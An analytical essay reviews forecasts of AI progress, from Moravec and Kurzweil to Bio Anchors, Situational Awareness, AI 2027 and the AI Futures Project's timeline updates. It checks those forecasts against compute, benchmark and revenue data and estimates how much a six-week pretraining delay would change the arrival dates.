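The economist Phil Trammell argued in July 2026 that research is also hard to divide among many agents. The result of one experiment often determines which one to run next, and agents working separately may pursue the same idea. If research output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling the number of agents makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Even with unlimited compute for experiments, *r* would then have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

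This objection is strongest if developers use better software mainly to run more copies of their AI agents. They could instead make each agent faster or more capable, which helps even when every step depends on the one before. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched its current speed-up however many people it hired. If so, AI is contributing more than extra workers could, though this conclusion relies on the same uncertain estimate of a tenfold gain in labour.

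Davidson now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely than he did before METR's study, but still far from inevitable. The study provides strong evidence that better models can supply much more research labour, but weaker evidence about how much that labour can achieve without more compute. Even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

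## Forecasts built on these trends and how they fared

To predict when growth in computing will lead to human-level AI, a forecaster has to estimate how fast computing grows and how much of it such an AI would need. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec based the second estimate on the brain, which he estimated does about 10 trillion calculations a second. He then extended the trend in computer prices to see when a machine that fast would be affordable. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website, quotes him as confident of "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010".

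Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power well before 2010, the date he had forecast, and one H100 GPU now exceeds it about a hundredfold. But nobody in 2010 knew how to program such a machine to do what a person does.

Ray Kurzweil used the same method with a higher estimate of the brain's speed, 20 quadrillion calculations a second. He predicted in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain around 2019, but none did. Nvidia's B200, which costs tens of thousands of dollars, reaches about a ninth of that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Kurzweil's better-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open.

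In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based a forecast on training compute instead of speed. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra averaged five guesses at how many FLOP it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, then calculated that growth in effective compute would reach that total in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, the premises were impressively correct, but the date was about 20 years too late.

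A wrong growth rate alone can make a forecast wrong by a decade. Suppose human-level AI needs a billion times today's effective compute. That would take 19 years if effective compute grew threefold each year, but nine if it grew tenfold. At the faster rate, lowering the requirement a thousandfold would bring the date forward by only three years.

### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner measured how far models had advanced from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and asked when they would make another jump of that size. His calculation did not use the brain as a reference point.

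He counted in orders of magnitude, which can be added together. Compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. By the end of 2027, he expected two to three more orders from compute and one to three from algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", or removing limits on how people can use a model, such as by giving it tools or more time to reason. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that a company could bring in like a new employee and leave to work on a project for weeks.

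| | Aschenbrenner's forecast | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, compared with GPT-4 | 100 to 1,000 times the compute by the end of 2027 | 24 times for Grok 4, perhaps up to 100 times for GPT-6 Astra |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 3 times a year | About 10 times a year, by Anson Ho's best guess |
| Largest cluster | About 1 million H100-equivalents around 2026 | About 1.5 million at Colossus 2 |
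| Drop-in remote worker | By 2027 | Not yet |

The figure for Astra assumes a nine-month run on 100,000 chips as fast as the B200, so the true number is probably lower. Ho's estimate also includes post-training, some of which Aschenbrenner counted as "unhobbling".

The overall forecast of improvement has done well. Astra scores about 40 points above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to 4.4 orders of magnitude of compute in three and a half years, slightly ahead of the pace needed to reach five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. Part of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which Aschenbrenner would have added separately.

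Aschenbrenner had much less evidence for how much five orders of magnitude would improve a model's abilities. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another such jump would produce something like an expert. But experts also learn a workplace's habits and history, and agents are still poor at that. No model in Epoch AI's November trial met the standard for an employee, though his forecast of an AI remote worker has a year left to come true.

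### The compute behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to forecast AI in detail. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the progress of a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

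AI 2027 introduces Agent-1, a fictional model from a company called OpenBrain, in late 2025. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 200 times as much as GPT-4. Grok 4, the largest training run with a published estimate, took an eighth as much as Agent-1. The scenario's compute supplement was closer on the world's total AI computing power. It assumed the total would grow 2.25-fold a year, and it grew about threefold in 2025.

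In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a change the scenario expected to take 12 months takes about 18. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%.

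By August 2026, the project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Models came this close to the scenario without training runs on the scale of Agent-1's. This is consistent with the evidence that better methods drove most recent progress.

AI 2027 describes a faster timeline than its writers expected. In April 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their medians were later. The most likely year can come before the median because AI could arrive only slightly earlier than that year but decades later.

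### Checking the thousandfold forecast

Suleyman expects effective compute to grow a thousandfold by the end of 2028. From April 2026, that is about 2.7 years, so effective compute would have to grow 13-fold a year (13^2.7 is roughly 1,000). Multiplying the yearly growth of compute by the yearly gain from software, and raising the result to the power of 2.7, gives a range of forecasts:

| Growth in compute per year | Software gain per year | Total after 2.7 years |
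|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.8× (compute needed halves every 8 months) | 1,300× |
| 2.5× | 2.8× | 200× |
| 5× | 2× | 500× |
| 5× | 10× | 39,000× |
| 5× | 50× | 3 million× |

The first row combines the measured growth in training compute with the efficiency figure in Suleyman's essay, and the result supports his forecast. If training compute slows to the growth rate of chip sales, the total falls to a fifth of his figure. The last three rows cover Ho's range for software and his best guess. With compute growth held fixed, the highest total is about 6,000 times the lowest.

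A thousandfold increase is a reasonable estimate, but the inputs don't justify stating it without a range. Suleyman goes further and writes that "none of it is speculative". The thousandfold figure may well be too low. If the capabilities index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain 38 points in 2.7 years. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that equals growth of about 16,000-fold.

The forecast will also be hard to grade because nobody can measure effective compute directly. In 2029, people could describe the same progress as a hundredfold or a hundred-thousandfold increase, depending on which estimate of software efficiency they use.

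### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with events in October 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

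| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
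| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026. His median forecast for revenue from the leading developers, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

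Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

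Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On a steady exponential path, a model whose score rises from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%.

Todd selected the measures himself, and most of them concern mathematics, programming or revenue. But the errors are too large and consistent for this selection to explain them all.

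### Why good forecasts of scores and sales don't settle the matter

A forecaster who correctly predicts how well models do on tests can still misjudge how much direction they need, because in both FrontierMath and METR's tasks somebody has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a solution.

Revenue measures real use more closely, since customers pay only for what they find worthwhile. But it doesn't show how closely people supervise AI agents, because a company pays the same price per token whether its programmers check every line an agent writes or let it run all night. Close supervision can even raise revenue, because people who catch an agent's mistakes ask it to try again. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion. Yet when the project updated its grades in August, AI's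 speed-up of research was further behind the scenario than most other measures.

Older tests have misled people in the same way. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people at a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

Forecasts about AI's effect on work have a worse record than forecasts about its test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions, had graded five by August. It marked one correct, an AI gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four wrong, including forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five prominent predictions are far from a representative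 sample, and some of the failed ones may only have been early, since programmers now leave much of their code to agents.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania makes the same distinction for the whole economy. He argues that the people who predicted rapidly improving AI were right, which makes the lack of visible job losses and economic growth more puzzling. But Todd and most other forecasters had expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Large effects may still come later, but because none have appeared so far, we can't use the record to judge how good anyone is at predicting them.

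### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

Few forecasters revise their dates as publicly as the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
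| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The 2025 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The milestones differ, so the rows are only loosely comparable. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

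When the dates moved later, Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and never had been. A two-year change in one forecaster's median was weak evidence for that claim, and Kokotajlo reversed most of that change within 12 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the reversal mainly to METR's time horizons doubling faster than the team had assumed.

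The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added a method that extrapolates the speed-up AI gives programmers. If programmers work *u* times as fast with AI, the method assumes that *u* − 1, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. On these estimates, *u* − 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

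The answer depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo's lowest plausible value, from a METR study, was 1.04. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average in an April survey. Counting from August 2026:

| Speed-up today | Doublings needed | Automated Coder, if *u* − 1 doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

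The team's full model lets the doubling time change as AI speeds up research and as growth in compute slows, but it depends on the same rough estimates. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that separate forecasts based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue gave nearly the same date. The forecasts aren't fully independent, though, because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

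METR's study of Anthropic then changed the whole team's forecasts. Its figures imply that AI alone has raised the company's pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their individual estimates of the chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

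In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. METR found that AI was helping much more than the team had expected. But if the true acceleration is only 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI has raised the pace by only about a quarter, and the case for 2027 is much weaker.

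Outsiders can't narrow that range without the evidence Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even Cotra, one of the most alarmed commentators, wants far more and better concrete evidence.

### What a six-week delay would change

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the delay substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

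Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. The median was two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The model predicts a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one:

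| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic is trying the 14-day period as an experiment, and Amodei has proposed making the longer one law. The estimates assume that developers apply the period to every new model until they reach the milestone, so each round of improvement takes longer and the delays add up. If developers postpone only a single training run, researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and start the run with better ones.

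Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could be enough for Anthropic to lose its lead over a competitor and still hardly change when powerful AI arrives. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so he has a reason to stress how little the delay achieves. His estimate also depends on an assumption in the model that AI will soon do most of the research. If progress depends more on large training runs, delaying one would matter more.

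### Forecasts of slower progress

Some people who follow the same evidence expect later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. One reason is that past observations are noisy, and a small change in the rate of acceleration can change the date considerably.

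Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, thought in August that the team's model was overconfident, so he cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. He suspected that agents' judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than their technical skill and become the bottleneck. Lifland worried about shortages of good training data. Both moved their forecasts earlier after METR's study, though the study didn't resolve either concern.

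If Naam is right that agents' time horizons are much shorter in real work than on benchmarks, forecasters who start from benchmark horizons are starting from too high a figure.

Other forecasters expect models to keep improving quickly but companies to change slowly. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) predicted rapid gains in capability, modest economic effects and no sudden takeoff. In it, Timothy B. Lee gave a 75% chance that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would exceed $500 billion in 2026. A similar group of companies, which included Google's parent Alphabet, passed that level within nine months, so Lee's caution about the economy didn't come from underestimating the investment.

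OpenAI's public target is also later than the AI Futures Project's date. According to The Indian Express, the company says it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance research on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This may be an easier goal than the AI Futures Project's, because such a model could be very useful without being able to replace every human researcher.
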